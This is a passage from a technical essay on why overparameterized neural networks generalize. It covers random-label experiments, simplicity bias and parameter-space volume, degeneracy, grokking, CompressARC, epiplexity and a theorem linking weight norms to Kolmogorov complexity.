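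Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to combine each input into one number, then places a unit's threshold just below each of these numbers. Suppose the combined inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Each unit outputs the amount by which the input exceeds its threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. At input 1 only the first unit is active, and it outputs 0.5, so it needs a weight of 2 to produce 1. At input 2 the first unit contributes 3, so the second unit needs a weight of −6 to cancel it. At input 3 the third unit needs a weight of 10.

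This network is correct on all three examples, but at input 4 it outputs 7. Each new weight corrects the output for one example without changing the outputs for earlier ones, and no step searches for a pattern. For CIFAR-10 pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

Networks fit random training labels very well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains why this counts against the claim that effective capacity is low because training can reach only a small part of the function class. If the reachable class were small, training error would be a good guide to test error, and networks would have to fit random labels badly.

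This doesn't contradict statistical learning theory, since a model can predict well without a guarantee, as nearest neighbor does. But the theory can't give a useful guarantee for any network that fits noisy labels exactly. If 10% of labels are unpredictable noise, the training error is zero and the test error is at least 10%, and more data can't close that gap.

Techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as weight decay, improve accuracy on new data but don't fully explain it. When Zhang and colleagues turned all of them off, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Making a network larger can also improve its test accuracy. In a pattern called double descent, test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data, then falls again as the model grows.

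A network that fits random labels may still learn something about the pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels, then on new pictures with real or random labels. The earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the paper attributes the harm to later layers becoming too specialized. So such a network is more than a lookup table, even though the first mapping it learned from pictures to labels was useless.

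### Simple mappings may take up more parameter space

Valle Pérez and colleagues propose that the parameter-function map strongly influences which mapping a network learns. If many more parameter settings produce one mapping than another, a search through parameter space is more likely to end at the first.

They tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and about 2,000 parameters, which could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible mappings. They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each mapping appeared. Many appeared repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all mappings were equally likely, because each would then have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The probability of the rth most common mapping was close to 1/(88.7r), which is about 1.1% for the most common and 0.0011% for the thousandth.

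If this rule holds down to the rarest mapping, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only about ten of those orders, so most of the range is extrapolated.

The common mappings were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each mapping's 128 outputs as a string and estimated its Kolmogorov complexity by a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings with a lot of repetition. They compared the results with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

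P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that a random setting produces the mapping f, K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network. The reason for the exponential is easiest to see if the settings are strings of bits. If a mapping requires particular values for only K of the bits and the rest can be anything, a fraction 2^(−K) of all settings produces it.

Under this account, training doesn't have to favor simplicity itself. If it is equally likely to end at any of the settings that fit the examples, a mapping with a million times more volume than another is a million times as likely to result. This could also explain the random-label result. Some fairly simple mapping with a large volume fits the real labels, but no simple mapping fits random ones, so training on them has to end at a complicated mapping.

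A correlation between simplicity and volume does not show that volume causes good generalization, so Mingard and colleagues varied how strongly networks preferred simple mappings. They used networks with ten hidden layers of tanh units, whose output is a smooth S-shaped function of their input. A wider spread of initial weights weakens the preference in these networks. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, and repeated this from 1,000 starting points. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker preference made far more errors on the other 64 inputs. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

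The weaker bias still gave the simplest mappings about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this wasn't enough because the number of mappings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), so mappings of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

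Mingard and colleagues also changed capacity directly by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the unbiased learner's errors but hardly affected the strongly biased network, which could have learned any of the complicated mappings but seldom did. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that selection can matter more than capacity, at least in a system small enough to measure.

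The weak point of the account is its assumption that training samples evenly from the settings that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues used the volumes and the training data to predict the complexity of the trained networks' mappings, and the predictions captured the main trends. But Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, finds that the match between training and random sampling holds for wide networks and can break down when networks learn features, meaning internal representations adapted to the data. Feature learning is probably important in the most capable models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds.

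### Degeneracy

Singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistics, offers an explanation for why some mappings have so much volume. Furman calls a parameter setting degenerate if the parameters can move in some direction without changing any output, at least to first order. For example, if a unit never becomes active, its outgoing weights can take any value, and the network behaves like a smaller one without that unit.

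The line y = acx + b from the first section shows how degeneracy creates volume. Suppose we draw a and c at random between −1 and 1. The slope ac has a 0.79% chance of being within 0.001 of 0, but only a 0.07% chance of being within 0.001 of 0.5. A slope near 0 is more likely because only one of the two numbers has to be near zero, and the other can take any value. If we tighten the tolerance from a thousandth to a millionth, a slope near 0 goes from being 11 times as likely as a slope near 0.5 to 21 times as likely.

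In this theory, the local learning coefficient summarizes this effect by describing how fast the volume of nearly equally good settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. A low coefficient means that the volume shrinks slowly and the solution tolerates changes to its parameters. Furman reports that in Bayesian learning, which weights every setting by how well it fits the data, the coefficient determines the error on new data to leading order.

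Gradient descent follows one path through parameter space instead of weighing all the settings as Bayesian inference does. Furman thinks degeneracy affects it differently, by making degenerate regions hard for training to leave, because the gradient is zero along a degenerate direction and small near one. This is plausible, but the classical theorems cover only the Bayesian case.

The argument from degeneracy to simplicity is also incomplete. An inactive unit clearly makes a network simpler, but it is harder to show that more degenerate solutions have shorter descriptions in general. Furman warns against a circular version, in which "simple" just means having a low learning coefficient. The claim that there is a bias toward simple solutions would then be true by definition and would not explain why those solutions predict well.

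### The route of gradient descent

The starting weights and the sequence of training steps can also determine the result. Zhang and colleagues show this for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, when there are at least as many weights as examples. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of an example's inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always combinations of the training inputs. Among the settings that fit the data exactly, only one is such a combination, and it has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

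The first section's example with a single data point, in which 1 goes to 3, is a case of this. Training from zero ended at a = b = 1.5, which has a norm of 2.12, the smallest of any pair that adds up to 3. The correct pair, a = 2 and b = 1, has a norm of 2.24, so gradient descent's bias toward small norms led to the wrong line.

Preferring the minimum-norm solution can work well on real data. Zhang and colleagues computed this solution for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a fixed formula to compare images. It fitted all the training labels exactly and misclassified only 1.2% of the test images. Preprocessing the images reduced the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. We can therefore use the norm to choose among solutions for one representation of the data, but not to judge which representation is better.

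Valle Pérez and colleagues doubt that networks generalize mainly because of the details of gradient descent. Networks also generalize when trained with other methods, including some that use no gradients, and replacing stochastic gradient descent with plain gradient descent changes accuracy by at most a few percentage points. These differences matter in practice but are small compared with the gap between a working classifier and random guessing.

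The route training takes can still have large effects in unusual conditions. In a 2017 experiment described by Valle Pérez and colleagues, Wu and others used a specially designed "attack" dataset to raise a standard network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%. Training also differs from Bayesian learning in that what a network learns early can affect what it learns later, as Furman points out. Some mappings with usable settings are also very hard for gradient descent to find, whatever their volume.

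### Why simpler should mean more accurate

Volume, degeneracy and the route of gradient descent could each explain why training favors simple mappings, but they don't explain why the simple mapping should be the right one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* calls this an explanatory gap. According to the paper, no known theorem does for the simplicity of an individual model what theorems about capacity do for a class of models. It also argues that the name "simplicity" makes a special assumption look like a familiar principle.

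The seven-input system shows why some assumption is necessary. For any learner and any 64 training examples, each target that matches the learner's answer on an unseen input has a counterpart that fits the same examples but gives the opposite answer on that input. Every learner therefore gets exactly half the unseen inputs right on average across all 2¹²⁸ targets, however strong its bias toward simple mappings.

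So a preference for simplicity helps only if simple targets are common in practice. Supporters can say that nature is simple, or that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* finds the first answer too sweeping to explain much, since the success of machine learning is part of the evidence that nature is simple. The second is easier to check for particular datasets. Mingard and colleagues accept that generalization depends on the data, and explain it by a simplicity bias combined with structured targets.

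Some mathematical guarantees apply to individual networks, including bounds based on how far a trained network can be compressed. They are useful only if networks that fit the data can be compressed under a scheme chosen beforehand. That is again an assumption about the problem, and it may well hold for photographs but not for random labels.

### Grokking

For modular addition, researchers know both the right answer and how a trained network computes it. Numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. Furman describes a small transformer trained on about 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, or some 3,800 sums. It soon gets all of these right but does no better than chance on the other pairs. After much more training, its accuracy on those pairs rises to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

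A table of the training sums would take about 26,000 bits, since each answer is one of 113 numbers. The network probably begins with something like this table, spread over its weights. Researchers who examined the weights after the change found a trigonometric algorithm that works for every pair.

The algorithm turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The network combines the values for a and b using identities such as

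cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is the correct answer. For 60 + 70, the correct answer 17 scores 1, but with k = 1 its neighbors 16 and 18 score 0.998. Adding a second frequency, such as k = 50, gives 17 a total of 2 and its neighbors only 0.06. The trained network uses a small set of frequencies in this way.

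A lookup table and the trigonometric algorithm fit the training sums equally well, so the examples alone can't have caused the change. Furman says researchers know that weight decay causes it in this case. This penalty on large weights keeps acting after the errors have almost disappeared, and it favors the algorithm over the table. He is less sure how far this explanation applies beyond such small experiments.

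Model size affects whether training finds the memorizing or the generalizing solution first. Song and Ye studied this with two-layer transformers trained on half of all modular division problems. For each model size, they measured the "generalization time", which is how long training took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems, and the "memorization time", which is how long it took to fit an equal amount of random data.

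Grokking does not always begin as soon as a model is big enough to memorize its training data. At their measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, models need about 55,000 parameters to memorize half of the division problems modulo 113. Many models above that size generalized at once, even though they had room to memorize all the training problems. Some slightly smaller models also solved both the training problems and the unseen ones, so they must have found a solution shorter than a table of answers.

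Grokking began at larger model sizes, roughly where memorization became faster than generalization. Bigger models memorize much faster. Song and Ye found that the memorization time in epochs (passes through the data) was about 12 × e^(11.1f), where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. A model takes about 3,100 epochs if the data would fill half its capacity, and about 37 if the data would fill a tenth.

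They extrapolated the memorization and generalization times to larger primes and predicted that above about 168, models of any size would fail to grok consistently. For the primes 197 and 199, no model size they tried grokked in all ten runs. However, the point where the two times cross is systematically offset from the start of grokking, and some memorization may happen during the runs that measure generalization time. The models are also tiny, with one attention head each.

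These results support the claim that a network with room for a lookup table won't necessarily learn one. But they also show that "training, not capacity" is too sharp a contrast, because capacity affects how quickly training reaches each solution. In modular arithmetic, the mapping a network learns can depend on its size and on when training stops. An account based only on the volume of each mapping omits this dependence on time.

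### Choosing a short description on purpose

Most networks favor short descriptions only implicitly, if at all. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC, a system that minimizes description length directly. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, and the task is to apply the rule to a new grid.

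CompressARC trains a new network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, using only that puzzle with its answer removed. Liao and Gu imagine a program that prints the whole puzzle and fills in the missing grid with whichever answer makes the program shortest. The program uses one seed (a stored number that determines the random choices) to generate random numbers, which it feeds to the network. The network gives a probability for each color in each cell, and a second seed selects colors that reproduce the known grids exactly.

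The first seed can be short if the random input needs little adjustment to suit the puzzle, and the second can be short if the network gives the correct colors high probabilities. Searching through actual seeds would take far too long, so CompressARC estimates their lengths with formulas that gradient descent can minimize. The missing grid adds nothing to the length, so the system fills it in using whatever pattern best compresses the rest of the puzzle.

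After about 20 minutes of training per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. A more conventional network that also trained only on the target puzzle solved 0.75%. This suggests that an explicit preference for short descriptions can lead a network to the intended rule from very little data, although the two networks also differ in architecture.

The architecture makes the result harder to interpret. Liao and Gu designed it by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recolored puzzles alike, using the benchmark's training puzzles as a guide. In the terms used for Boué's formula, they put much of their knowledge about the puzzles into the decoder. That is legitimate because they fixed the decoder before solving the evaluation puzzles, but it means short descriptions alone did not produce the 20%.

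The quantity that CompressARC minimizes also does not include the weights. At 16 bits each, the 76,000 weights would take about 1.2 million bits, while even a puzzle with eight full 30-by-30 grids and ten colors needs only about 24,000. With the weights included, the program would be much longer than the puzzle. CompressARC's success therefore depends on which weights gradient descent reaches, as well as on the length of the seeds.

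### Is simplicity a property of the function or of the weights?

The uncounted weights raise a general problem. Every setting of an architecture's weights has the same raw length, the number of parameters times the bits in each, so if training prefers simple solutions, it is unclear what makes them simple. Furman and a commenter named Artemy discussed this in the comments on Furman's 2026 post, which argues that deep learning is in effect a search for short programs that explain the data.

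Artemy objected that a neural network together with its weights is already a program, and that all the networks in the search are equally long. He thought Furman's claim should be about simple functions, meaning those with low Kolmogorov complexity. Performance on new inputs depends only on the function, so a lookup table and a trigonometric algorithm that give the same answer to every sum generalize equally well.

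Furman replied that there are three levels: the parameters, the "effective program" they implement, and the function that program computes. He compared a network to a programmable chip. Every configuration takes the same number of bits to specify, but one may set up a small circuit and leave most of the chip idle, while another uses all of it. Inactive units and other degeneracies can likewise make a network's effective program much smaller than its parameter count.

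He also argued that training can't respond directly to a function's simplicity. A function has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program for it exists, but gradient descent depends only on the current weights and nearby values. Two settings of the weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to training.

The line y = acx + b shows this. The settings a = 1, c = 2 and a = 4, c = 0.5 both give a slope of 2, so with the same b the two models give identical answers. Under gradient descent, the slope initially changes at a rate proportional to a² + c², which is 5 for the first setting and 16.25 for the second. If both models are then trained on new data that fit a different slope, the second model's slope initially changes more than three times as fast.

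Artemy and Furman are mostly answering different questions. Artemy is right that judging how a finished model will do on new inputs requires only its function. Explaining how training reached that function, or where more training would lead, also requires knowing how the weights implement it. The sampling experiments measure the total volume of weight space that implements a function, while degeneracy is a property of a particular setting of the weights.

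Artemy then suggested a compromise modeled on Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. A function's weight would be the probability that a network with random parameters computes it, which Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated. Furman guessed that this might be about 80% of the explanation, with the rest due to differences between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

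Artemy also doubted that a universal preference for simplicity could be enough to explain generalization, because architecture and altered copies of the training data affect it too. Zhang and colleagues' figures support this. With other techniques turned off, adding altered copies raised test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 72.95%. The altered copies supply specific knowledge, for example that a cropped picture of a dog still shows a dog.

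Furman's middle level also lacks a definition. If a network's weights change gradually from those that run one program to those that run another, its outputs change smoothly, and no obvious point separates the two programs. Furman acknowledges that his hypothesis needs a geometric account of programs that does not yet exist.

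## Where the information account and the computability account disagree

Furman's idea of an effective program involves both how long a program is and what it computes. The information-theoretic view measures length, and the computability view classifies what programs can compute. Four possible values of a single parameter show that whether a number is computable does not determine how much information it holds.

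### Four values of one parameter

Suppose a decoder reads a parameter's binary digits, and someone who knows n wants to describe its first n digits in as few bits as possible.

If the parameter is π/4, one short program prints as many digits as anyone asks for.

Suppose someone sets the digits by tossing a coin. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the standard result that describing n tosses takes at least n − c bits with probability at least 1 − 2^(−c). For a million tosses, the chance of shortening the description by more than 10 bits is below 1 in 1,000. A number made this way is also almost certain to be uncomputable.

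A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) mention an example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The generator in JAX, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. If the seed is 256 bits long, a million digits of output can be described by those 256 bits and the generator program. But if the generator is secure, no fast test that lacks the seed can tell the output from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that secure generators exist but have not proved it.

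The last value is h, the number whose nth digit records whether the nth program halts. No program can print all its digits, but about 20 bits are enough to describe the first million.

| Value of the parameter | Computable? | Bits for the first million digits, besides a fixed program | Time to recover the digits from that description |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | Yes | 0 | Short |
| Coin tosses | Almost certainly not | About 1,000,000 | Short |
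| Pseudorandom output, 256-bit seed | Yes | 256 | Short |
| h | No | 20 | No computable limit as n grows |

### Twenty bits for a million halting questions

The proof for h only requires counting. Let m be the number of programs among the first n that halt. Since m is a whole number from 0 to n, it takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits when n is a million.

Given n and m, a decoder can cycle through the first n programs, running one step of each at a time, until m of them have halted. The others will run forever, so the decoder writes 1 for each program that halted and 0 for each of the others, which gives the first n digits of h. For example, if n = 8, m = 3 and the programs that halt are numbers 2, 3 and 7, the decoder writes 01100010.

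Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives this argument for any set of whole numbers that a program can list, even if no program can decide which numbers are missing from the list. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* reports that some such sets need at least log₂ n bits for every n.

The proof doesn't make h computable, because no program can work out m for every n. The decoder always finishes, but no computable function of n bounds its running time. If one did, anyone could decide whether a program halts by running it for that long and checking whether it had stopped.

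A time limit on decoding can make the short description useless. Daylight and colleagues cite a 1968 result by J. Barzdins about one set of this kind. Under any computable time limit, the description of the first n digits must grow in proportion to n instead of log₂ n.

Information and computability are still related in the limit. Shen proves that a sequence is computable exactly when the number of bits needed to describe its first n digits, given n, stays below some constant for every n. For h, this number grows without limit, though very slowly. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of digits is enough to apply the test.

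Two weights can rank in opposite orders under the two accounts. Suppose the digits of one weight record a million coin tosses, followed by zeros forever. This number is rational and therefore computable, but it holds about a million bits. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, it would not let the network compute anything that a Turing machine can't. The number h would, although its first million digits hold only about 20 bits.

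The two accounts measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The P/poly results showed that a real weight adds power only if it holds the right digits in a form the network can read in time. The 20-bit count would not help a network that has to answer in polynomial time.

### What each account misses in a trained model

The information-theoretic view gives an upper limit on how much information a trained model's weights store, but it doesn't describe how the model uses them. If someone encrypts a language model's weights with a 256-bit key, a short program containing the key can convert the original weights to the encrypted ones and back, so the Kolmogorov complexities of the two files differ by at most about 256 bits plus a constant. But a network that used the encrypted file as its weights would produce gibberish.

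A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter limits how much text a model can have memorized, but it does not show whether the stored bits encode a list of answers or a method for finding them.

The computability account classifies mappings by the kind of machine they need, regardless of their size. Any finite table is computable, whether it has eight entries or more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Zhao's one-line proof is that a program can contain the whole table and give a default answer for every other input. Some program therefore prints the first million digits of h, although nobody knows which one.

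This matters for real models because they usually accept only finitely many inputs. The small transformers that Morris and colleagues trained read at most 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so they had about 2⁷⁰⁴ possible full-length inputs. Whatever their weights were, they computed a finite table. We can learn something interesting about such a model from the computability view only if we imagine a version of it that accepts inputs of unlimited length.

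Computability also does not determine how much data a learner needs. Every finite table is computable, so any labeling of any finite set of inputs matches some computable mapping. As Zhao points out, the class of computable mappings therefore has infinite VC dimension, so knowing that the target is computable does not guarantee that any number of examples will be enough to learn it.

A model can still do well on the inputs it meets in practice when the general problem is uncomputable. Zhao reports that in SV-COMP 2025, a software verification competition, automated tools settled whether each of 2,057 test programs halts, and that language models reached comparable accuracy. Turing proved that every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt must fail on some program, but those failures may be rare among the programs people write.

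### A common form for the three claims

In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao connects storage, computation and learning by writing all three claims in the same form:

there is a mechanism Φ in a class M whose error R(Φ, L) is 0,

where L is the target. For expressibility, M is the model's function class, and R is the largest error on any input. For computability, R is the same, but M contains only Turing machines that always halt. For learnability, M contains learning algorithms, and R is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input.

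Zhao finds that a PAC-learnable target must have a computable approximation, because the learner is an algorithm and has to produce something that can be evaluated. But a computable target isn't necessarily efficiently learnable, as AES shows.

The scheme doesn't fit its single formula exactly. PAC learning requires a small error with high probability, not an error of 0. Zhao's claim that every computable target is expressible is true only if the function class is unrestricted. Straight lines, for example, can't produce the squares, which are easy to compute.

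A "not PAC-learnable" result is also weak evidence about any particular trained model. Zhao accepts that models often succeed without a PAC guarantee, because real data occupy only a small, structured part of the space of possible inputs.

Systems based on statistical prediction proved many new theorems in 2026, which contradicts one of the paper's broader conclusions, Zhao's claim that such systems cannot prove mathematical theorems. The results fit better with the paper's own ranking of tasks, which puts theorem proving in the category where larger models should make the most reliable progress, because a computer can check every proof.

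### Epiplexity: structure for an observer with limited time

Pseudorandom digits have low Kolmogorov complexity because the measure sets no limit on the time needed to find the seed. A learner's time is limited, so Finzi and colleagues combine description length with a time limit and call the resulting measure of structure epiplexity.

Let X be a random source of data and T a time limit. The definition considers every program P that can, within T, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and also generate samples. From these it selects the program P* that minimizes

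|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of the best program. The value of the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

For n coin tosses, the best program gives every string the same probability. That program is very short, so the epiplexity is a small constant, and the entropy is about n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed looks almost the same as coin tosses to any observer limited to polynomial time. The output's time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test can gain, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. A million bits generated from a 256-bit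 seed would therefore have a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits, although the seed supplies only 256 bits of Shannon information.

The definition is meant for random sources, so it does not rank single numbers such as h. Finzi and colleagues tried the obvious version for individual strings and found that its value is below the same constant for every string.

The experiment tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Each rule tested was applied 48 times to rows of 64 cells. Transformers then learned to predict the last row from the first, using a dataset of 100 million tokens for each rule.

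| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbor's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, so on a ring of cells the row has only moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing from it. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can learn to recognize them without simulating every step.

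The information and computability accounts can't explain this difference, because all three rules have eight-bit descriptions and all three mappings are finite and computable in the same number of steps. The rules differ in what a learner with limited time can discover.

More computing power can even reduce epiplexity. In a second experiment with rule 54, some models could work through the intermediate rows, while others predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount of computation, the first group suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply. This is probably because those models had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program than a catalog of traveling patterns.

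For natural data, Finzi and colleagues limited computation to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and used models with up to 160 million parameters. English web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games. A collection of small images had the most total information but the lowest epiplexity, because more than 99% of that information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

These are estimates, since nobody can search through every program. The simplest method is to train a network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is 500,000 bits. This method isn't rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound itself. A more rigorous method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long and typically gives estimates several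 times smaller, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Both methods depend on how well the chosen networks learn.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. This lower bound grows far more slowly than their estimates for some natural data. They add that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on another task, since the model may have learned structure that the task doesn't need.

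*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a measure of the structure available in principle, regardless of how learning happens, and presents its own study of the resources learning uses as complementary. That description fits the definition of epiplexity, although the estimates come from real training runs. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), the existing estimates don't provide an easily computed signal that training could use to improve a model directly.

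### Small weights and short programs

Another attempt to join the accounts starts from the size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for a certain kind of transformer, the smallest weights that can compute a mapping f are closely related to the length of the shortest program for f:

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The left side sums the pth powers of the absolute values of the weights θ, measured in units of δ, the smallest step between permitted weights. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay usually keeps small. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

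The theorem assumes a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Its weights have fixed precision and a maximum size, but its working values are exact fractions, and its context grows by one position at each step. The mapping must be computable and have an output for every input.

A short program can describe a network with small weights. Suppose the network has N nonzero weights, each of which adds at least 1 to the left side of the formula. The program can list each weight's position, which takes about log₂ N bits, and its value.

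In the other direction, the proof encodes a program in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large matrix. A small circuit reads these positions, and the rest of the network runs the program.

For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero entries. But the formula describes a limit, and the construction in the proof approaches it slowly. For a program of that length, theproof's matrix has about 6.3 million entries, of which about 375,000 are nonzero. It stores only about 0.16 bits per entry, so it also stays within the limit on bits per parameter. The number of nonzero entries comes within a factor of two of the formula only for programs of around 13 trillion bits, though a better construction might do so for shorter programs.

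The theorem may explain why weight decay helps networks generalize. Musat also derives a bound on the error rate of a network that fits all its training examples. The bound is roughly the network's description length in bits divided by the number of examples, so it is informative only when there are more examples than bits.

Ordinary networks can find this condition hard to meet. With p = 2, a weight ten steps from zero adds 100 to the total, although a few bits can record its value. If a trained network has many such weights, its calculated description can easily be longer than its weight file.

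Musat also notes that the main result concerns only the best possible weights, not how training would reach them. No algorithm can find the minimum in every case, because it could then be used to compute arbitrarily large lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, and Shen proves that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem also does not support the idea that simple mappings take up more parameter space. When Musat considered very large networks with independent random weights, either networks with small weights became vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever produced any output. This leaves open whether other ways of choosing the weights would favor simple mappings.

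Unlike epiplexity, the theorem doesn't account for running time. A looped transformer with small weights could print the first million digits of h from the 20-bit count, but nobody could predict how many loops it would need.

| Account | Question it answers | Assumption about precision | What follows about a trained model | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic | How many bits can the parameters hold? | Finite, set by the number format and the data | An upper limit on what it has stored | How it uses what it has stored |
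| Computability | What kind of machine does the mapping need? | Exact real weights for anything beyond Turing machines | In floating-point arithmetic, it computes nothing that a Turing machine can't | How much it has stored, or how well it does on a finite set of inputs |
| Three claims in one form (Zhao) | Is the claim about expressing, computing or learning? | None in general; it depends on the function class | Good weights may exist without being learnable | How well this model does on ordinary data |
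| Epiplexity (Finzi and colleagues) | How much structure can a time-limited observer extract from the data? | Programs of finite length; no particular format for weights | An estimate of how much structure it absorbed in training | Which structure it learned, or whether that helps with another task |
| Weight-norm theorem (Musat) | How small can the weights be for a given mapping? | Fixed-precision weights, exact fractions as working values | If it is a looped transformer of this kind with small enough weights, it has a short description | That training found the smallest weights, or that the program runs quickly |

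## Whether training finds a setting that is known to exist

Musat proved that suitable small weights exist, but not that training would reach them. It is hard to check whether training does so for most networks, but the one-number model is an exception because we know the correct value of α and can compare it with the value gradient descent reaches.

### Gradient descent on one number

The bit-shift decoder's output for sample k is 2^(kτ) · α mod 1. Between jumps, the slope of this output with respect to α is 2^(kτ). At τ = 3, the slopes for the first three samples are 1, 8 and 64. At τ = 8, the slope for the last of 1,000 samples is 2⁷⁹⁹².

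Let the error be the average squared difference between the outputs f_k and the N samples s_k. Its gradient is

(2/N) · Σ 2^(kτ) · (f_k − s_k),

so the last sample usually outweighs all the others together.

For the samples 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875, the correct α is 343/512, or about 0.67. If training starts at α = 0.5, the outputs are 0.5, 0 and 0, and the gradient is −38.75. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves α by 3.9, almost four times the width of the range from 0 to 1, to a value unrelated to the correct one.

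With much smaller steps, gradient descent avoids the overshoot but gets stuck. The third output climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back each time α rises by 1/64, so the error has 64 separate valleys between α = 0 and α = 1. Starting from α = 0.5, gradient descent settles at about α = 0.514, where the outputs are 0.514, 0.112 and 0.894. Only the third is close to its target.

To reach another valley, training would have to change at least one of α's first six binary digits, which store the first two samples. Small steps never change these digits, and the gradient is useful only for adjusting the last three. With 1,000 samples of 8 bits each, there are 2⁷⁹⁹² valleys, and only one contains the answer. The smooth version of the formula has no jumps, but its output rises and falls just as rapidly, so it has the same problem.

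None of this matters to Boué, who gets α by joining the blocks 101, 010 and 111, with no search at all.

Gradient descent can also find α if someone designs the training around the decoder. Suppose it takes one step on each of three samples in turn, using only that sample, with step sizes of 1/2, 1/128 and 1/8192. Starting from 0.5, α goes to 0.625, then 0.65625, then 0.669921875, which is exactly 343/512. Each step writes one block of digits. This is Boué's encoding carried out with gradients, and choosing the step sizes requires knowing how the decoder works. Whether α is learnable therefore depends on the training procedure, even with the same model and data.

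### Periodic neurons and the digits of the data

The closest general result concerns periodic neurons, which apply a periodic function, such as the cosine, to a weighted sum of their inputs. Boué's smooth formula is almost a periodic neuron with one input. Since sin²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2, the formula amounts to a cosine neuron whose input is 2^(kτ) and whose weight is a multiple of β.

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied the function

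cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩).

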